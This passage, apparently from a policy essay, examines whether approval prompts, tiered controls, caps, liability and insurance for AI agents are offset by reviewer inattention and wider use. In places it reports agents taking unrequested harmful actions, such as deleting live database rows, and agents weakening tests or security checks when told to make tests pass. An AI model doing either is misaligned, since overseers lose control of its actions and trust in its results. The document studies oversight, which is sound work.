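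Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. Agents' work keeps getting cheaper as the cost of computing falls, but checking that work depends on human time, so its cost falls much more slowly. They conclude that firms will increasingly find it profitable to use unverified work, because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk. This prediction is theoretical, and they do not measure how much firms check.

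### Recruiters with good and bad advice

The best-known experiment on the economic account, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates today's agents. The paper begins with a model in which a person can either follow an AI's advice or make an effort to find the right answer. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI's advice has an 80% chance of being right in every case, the person checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the chance is 95%, the person checks nothing and gets 5% of cases wrong. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, at least until it is nearly perfect. For simplicity, Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always produces the right answer.

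To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. He could check their decisions against the applicants' scores on an international skills test. Some recruiters got no help. The others got recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs were. The first 12 applications were practice. The table shows estimates for the other 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

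| Help | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect AI | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, their advantage was borderline statistically significant.

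Dell'Acqua concluded that good advice makes people "fall asleep at the wheel", but the time recruiters spent on each application supports a narrower reading. Those with the 85%-accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the good advice did not make them work less than they would have alone. The weaker AI made people work harder, perhaps because weighing doubtful advice takes time.

The behavioural economist Jason Collins notes in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so the recruiters who used it would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate if they had accepted everything it recommended. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the two groups' instructions differed only in details such as whether the AI had performed "well" or "very well". He is more optimistic about the result for time and effort.

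That criticism also counts against a purely economic explanation. Every recruiter could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, on top of an average hourly rate of about $40. A recruiter with the 85% AI who wanted only to maximize earnings would have copied its answers, finished early and collected a larger bonus. Instead, the recruiters put in too little effort to improve on the AI but did not trust it enough to benefit fully from it.

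Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a similar mixture in an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the economic account predicts, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people.

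An approval prompt is a harder case than either experiment. The clerk may have information the payments agent lacks, such as that a supplier has just closed, so copying the agent is not always best. Also, an agent fooled by a fake invoice may be as confident about it as about a real one.

### One dangerous command among many

The most direct evidence on agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

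Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Late in a session, they did little better than someone who refused 3% of prompts at random, the share that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work.

This decline is consistent with vigilance research, but it explains only the smaller part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work, and some may not have recognised the danger. The early and late groups may also differ, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

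Such a decline could easily mislead a firm. If it tests an approval step on fresh reviewers who catch 17% of dangerous actions, and tired reviewers then catch 5%, the decline offsets about 70% of the protection the firm expected, even though nobody has decided to take more risk.

By Anthropic's counts, the testers would also have added little to the automated check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so people and the check together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers had caught the missed commands at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps a few of the commands were hard for anyone to recognise.

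In daily use, a reviewer working behind such a check might do even worse. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous. If the check blocks 89% of those, the reviewer sees about two dangerous actions in almost 1,000, and weeks may pass without one. This is close to the steady reliability that Parasuraman and colleagues found hard to supervise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers may check these changes more carefully than the testers did if they are rare and obviously important, but the experiment did not test this.

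The experiment has serious limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned that no command could do real harm there. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the rate at which the check blocks harmless work.

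For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor guide to how often a clerk would catch a fraudulent payment. These limits are a weaker explanation for the fall within a session, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

### What developers say about their own reviews

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was more common among developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions.

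The links are weak, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.22 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and the other eight supervision activities showed no significant link. The cause could also run the other way, since a developer who has approved a lot of code without understanding it will find the agent harder to supervise later. The link with other work resembles the cockpit result, in which people missed failures only when they had something else to do. But the survey question gave saving time as the reason for approving the code, so we cannot tell from the answers whether developers' attention lapsed or they chose to save time.

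Developers seem to review an agent's actions less carefully than its code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A firm that judges its reviewers by how well they check an agent's finished work could therefore fail to notice when they approve its actions without close review.

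They did distinguish between actions to some extent. About 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let one use the internet or connected tools that way. This suggests that some of the lapses are choices, because inattention alone would not obviously lead people to review access to sensitive files more closely. Skipping a close look can also be reasonable when an action is familiar or harmless, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

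The study found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with more care. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers.

### Whether higher stakes restore care

Much of this evidence fits both explanations. The table shows what each predicts if a firm changes the conditions under which its clerk reviews payments.

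| Change | If the clerk chooses to save effort | If the clerk's attention fails |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk has no other work | More care, because checking costs less | More care, because nothing competes for attention |
| The agent's error rate visibly goes up and down | More care, because mistakes seem likelier | More care, because the agent no longer seems steady |
| The clerk sees 50 good payments in a row | Less care, because mistakes seem rarer | Less care, because attention fades |
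| The clerk bears more of the loss from a missed error | Much more care | Little change |

Only the change in the clerk's own stakes distinguishes the two. To interpret the result, a researcher would need to measure effort as well as errors. If the clerk spends longer on each payment but catches no more bad ones, the clerk is trying and failing. If neither the time nor the number caught changes, the penalty may be too small. In the earlier example, where one payment in 1,000 is bad, a clerk who would lose $100 gains 9 cents from a check. Raising the loss to $1,000 makes a check worth 90 cents, well below its $3 cost if the clerk values five minutes at the same rate as the firm. A perfectly rational clerk would ignore any penalty below about $3,300.

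Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tried something close to this test with airline pilots in a flight simulator. Making some pilots more accountable for how they flew had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the results, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

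Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later found that students, unlike the pilots, made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This may be because professional pilots already hold themselves to a high standard, so a little more accountability adds nothing, while students in a laboratory start with almost no reason to care. A clerk who never hears about bad payments is more like the students, and making that clerk answerable for them would probably help at first. Neither result shows that accountability would keep a reviewer alert through fifty prompts in a row.

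Outside the laboratory, people are not always more careful when the stakes are higher. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, complacency and automation bias tend to increase where the workload is heavy and the consequences are serious. The review adds that people in those settings often consciously choose to rely on automation they know is imperfect. This supports the economic account, but a heavy workload also makes it harder to spare time for checking just when mistakes do the most harm.

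Dell'Acqua suggested that stronger incentives might keep recruiters alert, but every recruiter had the same bonus scheme, so the experiment could not test this. Nobody appears to have varied what reviewers of AI agents stand to lose, so the evidence about them is only indirect.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the developers with the most reason to worry did not review agents' actions more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven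 types of action.

These answers are only weak evidence that higher stakes do not restore care. The economic account depends on what the reviewer personally stands to lose, and a failure in a medical system hurts patients more than the developer who approved a command. Developers on critical projects may also rely on later tests to catch mistakes, which would be risk compensation, though possibly a sensible kind. The survey records habits at one point in time, so it cannot show whether any developer became more or less careful after learning of a danger.

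Anthropic has some evidence from real projects, where users did have something to lose. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users evidently did not stop every such action, even with their own work at risk. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. The figures also exclude sessions that were not flagged, including any in which a careful user refused a dangerous command and nothing went wrong.

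## Estimating the net effect, and the studies that would settle it

To estimate an offset share, a researcher needs to know how much harm the control prevents if behaviour stays the same, and how much behaviour changes once the control is in place. Anthropic's August 2026 figures on Claude Code provide rough estimates of both. They are the nearest data available, but they compare manual approval of a coding agent with an automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode, so they don't directly measure the effect of tiers.

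### A rough estimate from Claude Code

The rate of serious, unrequested harm in the flagged Claude Code sessions was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. Anthropic also reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review.

If people did the same work in both modes, auto mode would cut harm from 6.3 to 2.4, a fall of 62%. If they did 25% more work in auto mode, and the extra work was as likely to go wrong as the rest, harm would be 3.0 and the fall would shrink to 52%. The offset share, meaning the fraction of the reduction lost to extra work, would be 1 − 3.3/3.9, or about 15%. The amount of work would have to grow about 2.6-fold to cancel the whole reduction.

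LeadDev, a trade publication for software managers, describes a University of Chicago study in which companies that used Cursor's coding agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies that didn't. Using that figure for growth would raise the offset share to 24%.

MIT Sloan reports much larger increases from a study of more than 100,000 developers. Compared with using no AI tools, coding activity rose by 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and by 180% once developers also used agents that work unattended. Adding unattended agents therefore raised activity from 240% of its original level to 280%, an increase of only 17%. The full 2.8-fold rise would more than cancel the gain, but it also includes the move from no AI tools to supervised agents.

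The estimate also depends on how well the control works:

offset share = growth in use × (harm that remains ÷ harm that the control prevents)

| Growth in use | Control cuts harm by 62% | Control cuts harm by 40% | Control cuts harm by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 25% | 15% | 38% | 100% |
| 39% | 24% | 59% | 156% |

The same 25% growth that only slightly reduces the benefit of a strong control cancels the benefit of a weak one. The 15% figure therefore depends on the 62% figure, which there are good reasons to doubt.

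### Why 15% is an illustration and not a finding

The harm figures come from flagged sessions, not a random sample. Suppose that 63 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode are harmful, and that the safety systems flag all 63. If they also flag 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found, even though auto mode has prevented no harm. Longer sessions might well trigger more false alarms, because they contain more actions. Nothing suggests that false alarms explain the whole gap, but the published rates can't rule it out.

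The harm rates and the output figure also come from different groups of users. Anthropic took the harm rates from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and the output figure from Team and Enterprise customers. It doesn't say whether those customers' output rose after they adopted auto mode or was already higher. If more productive developers adopted it sooner, auto mode could have caused almost no growth in output, and the offset could also be close to zero.

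The 6.3% baseline is also too high if users kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. If the right baseline were 4%, auto mode would prevent 40% of the harm instead of 62%, and the offset share would be 38%.

A shift to riskier tasks would also raise the true offset share, because the 2.4% already includes any harm from that shift. If auto mode would have cut the rate to 2.0% on the old mix of tasks, the expected fall was 4.3 points. The actual fall after 25% growth was 3.3 points, so the offset share is 23%.

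Multiplying by 1.25 may count some of the growth twice. If people ran the same number of sessions but did 25% more in each, the 2.4% already includes the extra work. In that case, the rate without the extra work would have been about 1.9%, and the offset share would be 11%.

Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so 15% isn't a safe upper or lower limit. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers are missing.

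### What a better study would record

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*. They favour proportionate controls, with quick review of routine updates and closer review of risky changes, but leave it to future studies to find out "whether developers find ways around them".

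Three studies could do much to answer the question. One would use the dates on which Anthropic made auto mode the default for different customers. Another would randomly assign tier labels to agents with identical controls. The third would follow a firm as it introduced tiers one department at a time. Each should record every way deployers can adjust, because a study that measures only review time will miss a firm that checks just as carefully but runs twice as many agents.

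| Where behaviour can change | Change of default | Random labels | Phased introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Sessions and pull requests per user | Tasks given to each agent | Agents in use, including unapproved ones |
| Permissions | Standing permissions, and sessions with all checks off | Requests for wider access | Actual access, compared with the firm's register |
| Task severity | Share of actions that affect live systems | Share of tasks that are hard to undo | Share of actions in each class of reversibility |
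| Review time | Seconds spent on each remaining prompt | Seconds spent on each approval | Seconds per approval, and reviewer hours in each tier |
| Planted errors caught | Share of dangerous test prompts that users refuse | Share of test errors that staff catch | Share caught in each tier, every month |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale for task severity. It grades twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating other agents, largely by how hard they are to undo. Drafting an email is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. A researcher could use the scale to see whether a firm's payments agent had moved from drafting payments to sending them, even if the number of tasks stayed the same.

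The same paper, a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons and several universities and companies, addresses the harder problem of telling real approval from reflexive approval. It has five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. In T2, a person approves every material action. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent belongs in T2 only if the firm's settings require approval and its logs show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show people approving by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

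Each of these signs can mislead on its own. A long approval time may only mean that a clerk left a payment open during lunch. A rejection rate, like the 3% in Claude Code, doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right things. Hsu and colleagues therefore also recommend planting proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

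Planted errors measure the most important outcome, whether reviewers catch mistakes, but they can also affect it. People miss rare errors more often than common ones, so a firm that plants an error in every twentieth payment may make its clerks more alert and wrongly conclude that they were already alert before the test. A comparison between groups can still be fair if every group gets planted errors at the same low rate. Hsu and colleagues add that workers need protection against punitive use of such tests. They also leave open whether a reviewer's score predicts how well that person handles unusual cases in real work.

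Calculating an offset share requires the expected fall in harm, however complete the records of behaviour are. For an automated control, a firm can estimate this fall by replaying old work. Suppose 60 of last quarter's actions were harmful, and the new control stops 36 of them when run on the saved records. The firm should then expect 24 harmful actions a quarter if nobody changes what they do. If it gets 33, the fall is 27 instead of 36, and the offset share is 25%.

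Anthropic has done something similar with synthetic attacks. It worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen auto mode, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The comparison did not involve user behaviour. But the attacks were much more malicious than ordinary work, so a firm would need to replay its own records to know what to expect.

### Using Anthropic's change of default

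Auto mode was optional at first. Anthropic added it to the Team plan on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), extended it to the Pro plan in May, and had made it available to all users by 10 July. The weakness of the 25% figure is that people who used auto mode in those months had chosen it.

Customers did not choose when the default changed. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the same change came on 25 September for people who reach Claude through other cloud companies or have telemetry (usage reporting) turned off, and on 28 September for every remaining plan. Team customers therefore had the new default about six weeks before Enterprise customers.

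A researcher could compare how much each group changed. Suppose harmful sessions per 1,000 users fell from 40 to 25 on the Team plan, and from 40 to 37 on the Enterprise plan over the same weeks. The Enterprise figure suggests that the Team figure would have fallen by three anyway, so the new default prevented 12 harmful sessions per 1,000 users. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) uses this method, known as difference in differences, to estimate how adopting Cursor affects the speed of software projects and the quality of their code, so it is a precedent for the method but not for measuring harm. The University of Chicago study that LeadDev describes found no significant rise in the rate at which developers soon reversed their changes. But it compared 24 organisations with only eight, and that rate is a poor measure of harms such as deleted databases.

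The researcher should compare everyone on one plan with everyone on the other, regardless of which mode they used. Users who had already set their own default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, so comparing auto mode users with everyone else would reintroduce self-selection.

Two other changes would make the result harder to interpret. On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computing that auto mode's check uses, so those customers got a cheaper check as well as a new default. On 22 September, it moved the Pro plan and the standard Team plan to a more capable model by default. The cleanest comparison therefore ends on 21 September, after five and a half weeks. That may be too short to show the full response, since firms take time to give agents more work.

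A study might be able to follow some Enterprise customers for longer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the default for every plan came with a particular version of the software, so a customer who hadn't updated it would still start in manual mode. But firms that put off updates may run agents more or less carefully than other firms. Measuring harm could be even harder, because Anthropic graded only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and large companies may be the least likely to agree.

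If economists who follow Peltzman are right, Team users should have started more sessions, widened their agents' access and moved to riskier tasks after 14 August, compared with Enterprise users. Injury researchers would expect the same changes but a smaller total effect, which would cancel well under half of the expected gain.

When Anthropic published its figures, 25% of interactive sessions started with all checks off. If users turned checks off because the prompts were tiresome, as critics of heavy controls argue, that share should have dropped once auto mode removed most of the prompts. If it stayed at 25%, tiresome prompts were probably not the main reason.

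The remaining prompts could test whether people pay more attention when they are asked for approval less often. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Defenders of proportionate controls would expect users to read these rarer prompts more carefully, spend longer on them and refuse more of the dangerous test commands. Researchers who study attention would be less hopeful, especially where users had gone for hours without seeing a problem. The default change can't test whether a "low risk" label makes people careless, because nobody received a label.

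### Putting random labels on identical agents

A firm could test the effect of labels directly by keeping the controls on a set of agents the same and showing some teams the label "low risk", others "high risk" and the rest no label. Any difference between the teams must then come from the label or from chance.

A firm shouldn't tell its staff that a dangerous agent is safe. It can avoid this by using only agents near a tier boundary, where qualified assessors disagree and either label is honest. It should also assign labels by team instead of by person, because colleagues will soon notice if the same contract summariser has two labels.

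Critics of light tiers would be right if the "low risk" teams gave the agent more work, asked for wider access, used it for tasks harder to undo, spent less time on each output and caught fewer planted errors. If those teams only used the agent more, and caught just as many errors, the label would have encouraged use without reducing care. Proportionate controls would gain support if the "high risk" teams spent longer on each output and caught more errors than teams with no label.

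Economists would expect a label to matter only as far as it changes what people believe about the risk. Its effects on workload, access and checking should therefore fade as staff learn from experience how often the agent makes mistakes. Injury researchers would expect small differences on every measure. If attention is the main problem, all three groups should catch fewer errors after a long run of good outputs, whatever the label.

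The experiment could also help explain why teams avoid heavy controls. A label alone adds no work, so it gives them no burden to avoid. If the "high risk" teams still moved their work to unapproved tools, they would be doing so because of fear or stigma, and lighter controls would not bring them back.

The main obstacle is size. Suppose the label raises the share of harmful sessions from 5% to 6%. The usual formula for the number of sessions needed in each group is

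n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 builds in two common standards: a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With p₁ at 0.06 and p₂ at 0.05, the result is

n = 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 8,200

So the firm needs roughly 8,000 sessions per group, and more in practice, because sessions by the same person or team resemble each other. Harm is also likely to be much rarer than 5% outside a set of flagged sessions. If the true rates were 6 and 5 in 10,000, the firm would need about 860,000 sessions per group.

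Planting errors makes the experiment far more practical, because the researcher chooses how many to plant. By the same formula, distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 40% one takes only about 385 planted errors per group, which a medium-sized firm could manage in a few months. The firm would learn whether the label changes how well people check, but it would still have to estimate how much harm the missed errors would cause.

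### Introducing tiers one department at a time

Neither of those studies involves a complete tier scheme. To study one, a firm would have to record how its departments use agents before it introduces tiers, then bring the departments into the scheme in random order. With 12 departments, it might add three every four months. The departments still waiting would show how agent use was changing for other reasons, such as a better model or lower prices.

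Suppose the finance department joins first. If economists who follow Peltzman are right, the department should soon run more agents, give them wider access and let them handle larger payments, mainly in the high tier, where the new controls make the biggest difference. Injury researchers would accept all of that but still expect total harm to fall by more than half the amount predicted from the replayed records.

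Critics of heavy controls would look for agents whose scores cluster just below the boundary of the top tier. A cluster would not prove that departments had slanted their answers to lower the scores, because a department can also get below the boundary by making its agent safer. The firm should ask outside assessors to score a sample of agents without seeing the official tier. If they regularly give higher scores than the department did, the department has probably been slanting its answers. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and they want pilot projects to test whether evidence from logs is enough to counter it.

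Some avoidance will leave no trace in the register. Jha and colleagues describe developers who, under time pressure, tell an agent to make a failing test pass or to ignore a security check. The agent may then weaken the control itself. They report that the frequency of such instructions is largely unmeasured. A firm that keeps its agents' logs could count these instructions before and after each department joins. It could also search network records for unregistered agents, but it would miss those that employees run on their own phones.

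The results would support critics of light tiers if low-tier agents, once classified, gained access and took on harder tasks faster than similar agents in departments still waiting for classification. If the problem is attention, high-tier reviewers should start well and then catch fewer planted errors each month, while still spending as long on each approval.

Defenders of tiers claim that they work better than a single set of rules. A comparison with the waiting departments can't test that claim, so the firm would need to give some departments uniform controls that take up the same number of reviewer hours. The defenders would be right if the departments with tiers caught more planted errors among high-risk actions, used fewer unapproved tools and had less total harm than the departments with uniform controls.

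The study would need a longer timetable to capture slow responses. On this one, the comparison ends when the last three departments join, a year after the first three. A finance director who waits for a full year of clean results before raising the payments agent's limit would act just as the study was closing. With only 12 departments, one unusually bold manager could also change the result, so several firms would need to run the same study and pool their data. Departments that share an agent or a reviewer would have to join at the same time. Otherwise, the reviewer's extra work for one department could lower the standard of checking in another that had not yet joined, which would make the scheme look better than it was.

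## How tier schemes can be built to leave less room for offsetting

### Limiting use and choosing what to make safer

If deployers respond to extra safety by using agents more, the most direct remedy is to limit use. A cap on what the payments agent can transfer applies no matter how safe the finance director thinks the agent is. Philip Trammell suggests combining safety requirements with a cap. In the earlier example, where a firm responded to better safety by tripling its use, a cap would have meant that its chance of avoiding disaster rose from 61% to 78% instead of falling to 47%.

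The cap lowers the firm's expected payoff from 1.89 to 1.56, so the director always has a reason to ask for a higher cap, and a cap that the director can raise alone won't last. Staff can also get around a poorly designed cap. If the agent can pay at most $5,000 at a time, someone can split a $12,000 invoice into three payments, so the cap needs to limit the monthly total as well.

Trammell also favours safeguards that protect the work a system would do anyway but do little for the riskier work that deployers are holding back. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices a month from known suppliers and gets 1% wrong. The director withholds another 200 from new suppliers because the agent would get 10% of them wrong. A program that checks account numbers against the supplier file might cut the errors on known suppliers from ten to five. New suppliers aren't in the file, so the director has no new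 reason to hand over their invoices.

A fraud detector that cuts the error rate on new suppliers to 4% does not improve the agent's current work. If the director hands over the 200 invoices because of it, the agent's errors rise from ten to 18. The firm still gains if its clerks were getting more than eight of those 200 wrong. It may also need the detector if it plans to automate those payments anyway, and Trammell accepts that there are other reasons to work on the most dangerous systems.

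### Whether to hide safety gains

All else equal, Trammell prefers safety work that people believe is less effective than it is. The extreme case is a secret improvement. In the model, a firm that doesn't know about the improvement has no reason to use AI more, so it gets the full safety benefit.

The cap achieves this at the same cost to the firm and without deceiving anyone. Secrecy also causes problems that the model leaves out. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that the law should push developers to give deployers clear, accurate information, because deployers need it to judge how far to rely on an agent. Informed customers also tend to choose better agents, which rewards the developers who build them. A developer who hid a safeguard would lose that reward, and its customers might keep paying for checks they no longer needed.

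Few safeguards could stay secret anyway. A firm knows about the approval step it installed, and Trammell points out that a lab normally has to know about a safety technique to use it. A developer could say nothing about a filter on its own servers, but customers would eventually notice fewer incidents. Safeguards against rare disasters would stay secret longest, because customers have little experience of such disasters to learn from.

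Telling people how well a safeguard works, as one commenter on Trammell's essay suggests, reduces offsetting when they overestimate it. The finance director's monthly report could replace "a person approved every payment" with the number of planted errors the clerk caught. If the number is low, the director has a reason to give the agent less work. But if the approval step works well, accurate information will encourage wider use, and only a cap will prevent that.

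### Smaller steps and outside assessors

People who worry more about avoidance want gradual steps between tiers, independent classification and controls that cost little to follow. In the earlier example, where controls cost an extra $10,000 a year for scores of 50 and above, owners gained by understating any of 19 scores.

Suppose the firm replaces that step with four smaller ones, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, each adding $2,500. If understating still costs $500 a point, it now pays only at the four lowest scores in each new tier, or 16 scores in all. Smaller steps therefore give almost as many owners a reason to understate, but an owner who does so escapes only a quarter as much control.

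They also make audits more practical. Suppose an outside assessor rescores one agent in ten and always spots an understated score. Leaving other costs aside, the penalty must exceed $100,000 to deter an owner who would save $10,000 by understating a score, but only $25,000 to deter one who would save $2,500. Few firms would fine their own departments either amount, though suspending an agent for some months might cost a department as much.

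Outside approval is not enough by itself. German supervisors approved the banks' risk models, and the banks still understated their risks. An assessor should therefore compare the scores with what the agents later did, and the department that owns an agent shouldn't choose who assesses it.

Outside assessment takes time, which adds to the burden that causes avoidance. Less burdensome controls reduce avoidance, but they also limit the agent's workload less, so a firm that adopts them has a greater need for a cap.

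### Asking for approval less often

Researchers who blame inattention would give reviewers fewer, more important decisions, test them with planted errors, and let software check the rest. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping an action for review only when the loss the review is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. By that rule, the $3 check from the earlier example is worth making on a $40,000 payment with a one in 200 chance of being wrong, but not on a $200 payment with a one in 10,000 chance.

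When Xu and colleagues applied the rule to records of 1,000 runs by coding agents, it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, no insurer has a long record of claims against agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated the losses from rules they wrote. They also assumed how much each intervention would reduce a loss, and a clerk who approves payments without reading them would prevent much less than that.

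These remedies can undermine each other. A good automated check leaves the clerk with even less to find, and it may reassure the director enough that they give the agent harder work. Planted errors give the clerk something to find, but they take up reviewing time, and someone has to intercept every one the clerk misses. If the automated check catches nearly everything, the firm may do better to drop routine approval and have the clerk review only new suppliers and large sums.

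### Making deployers pay for the harm

A firm that had to pay for all the harm its agents cause would have its own reasons to limit what those agents can do. How much the law encourages this depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose each payment by the agent saves the firm $3 but causes suppliers an average of $4 in losses, even with reasonable care. Under negligence, a careful firm owes the suppliers nothing, so it gives the agent every invoice it can. Under strict liability, the firm would have to cover those losses, so it would lose $1 on each payment and stop. Herbosch notes that negligence may fail to limit how much of a harmful activity people do. This weakness is serious here because wider use is one of the easiest ways for a deployer to offset a control.

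Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, doubt that US courts would find it unreasonable to use an AI agent for a particular task, just as courts don't weigh the costs and benefits of each trip in an SUV. They recommend strict liability for some harms from AI. They also discuss vicarious liability, under which employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Legal scholars have proposed extending it to AI agents, but no court had done so when the paper was written.

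Herbosch thinks strict liability is too rigid for deployers, and would expect more care from them as they learn more about the agent. In simple cases where the deployer has all the relevant information, this would be close to strict liability. A firm with years of records on its payments agent might face nearly that standard, while a firm that had just bought the agent would not.

### When insurance makes deployers more careful

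Insurance can weaken or restore these incentives. Suppose the payments agent has a 2% chance each year of making a $200,000 mistake, and a $1,500-a-year precaution would halve that chance.

| Firm's insurance | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Worth $1,500? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Firm pays the first $50,000 (the deductible), fixed premium | $500 | No |
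| Same deductible, premium falls with the risk | $2,000 | Yes |

In the last row, the precaution saves the insurer $1,500 a year in expected claims, and the insurer passes this on as a discount. The insurer can offer the discount only if it knows that the firm takes the precaution, so it has to monitor the firm or make the precaution a condition of cover.

The premium also has to rise with use, because at a fixed premium a firm that doubles its agent's workload pays nothing more for the added risk. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, charging every customer the same price undercharged firms that used agents for financial work by up to $55,000 per task and overcharged low-risk customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers base premiums partly on safeguards and test scores, and work with AI developers to track how much each customer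 uses its agents. If an insurer relied on a firm's own tier ratings, the firm would have another reason to understate them.

Evidence from other fields on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a US study in which safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them, and then became 30% safer still. Insurance for large pollution accidents, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm and at best helped a little. Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing any harm, for example by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden.

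Deductibles, risk-based premiums and monitoring can work for deployers as well as developers. The article's case for compulsory insurance is limited to catastrophe cover for a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Ideally, they would jointly own a single specialist insurer. The reasons are particular to these companies, which race each other and could all be damaged by a disaster at one of them.

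The article considers a broad requirement worse if it includes deployers, because insurers would spread their effort over many small policies and do little to prevent losses under each. A bank with thousands of agents might still get close attention, because insurers put the most effort into their largest policies. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance company, although the company didn't fund the research.

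### What insurance does for deployers now

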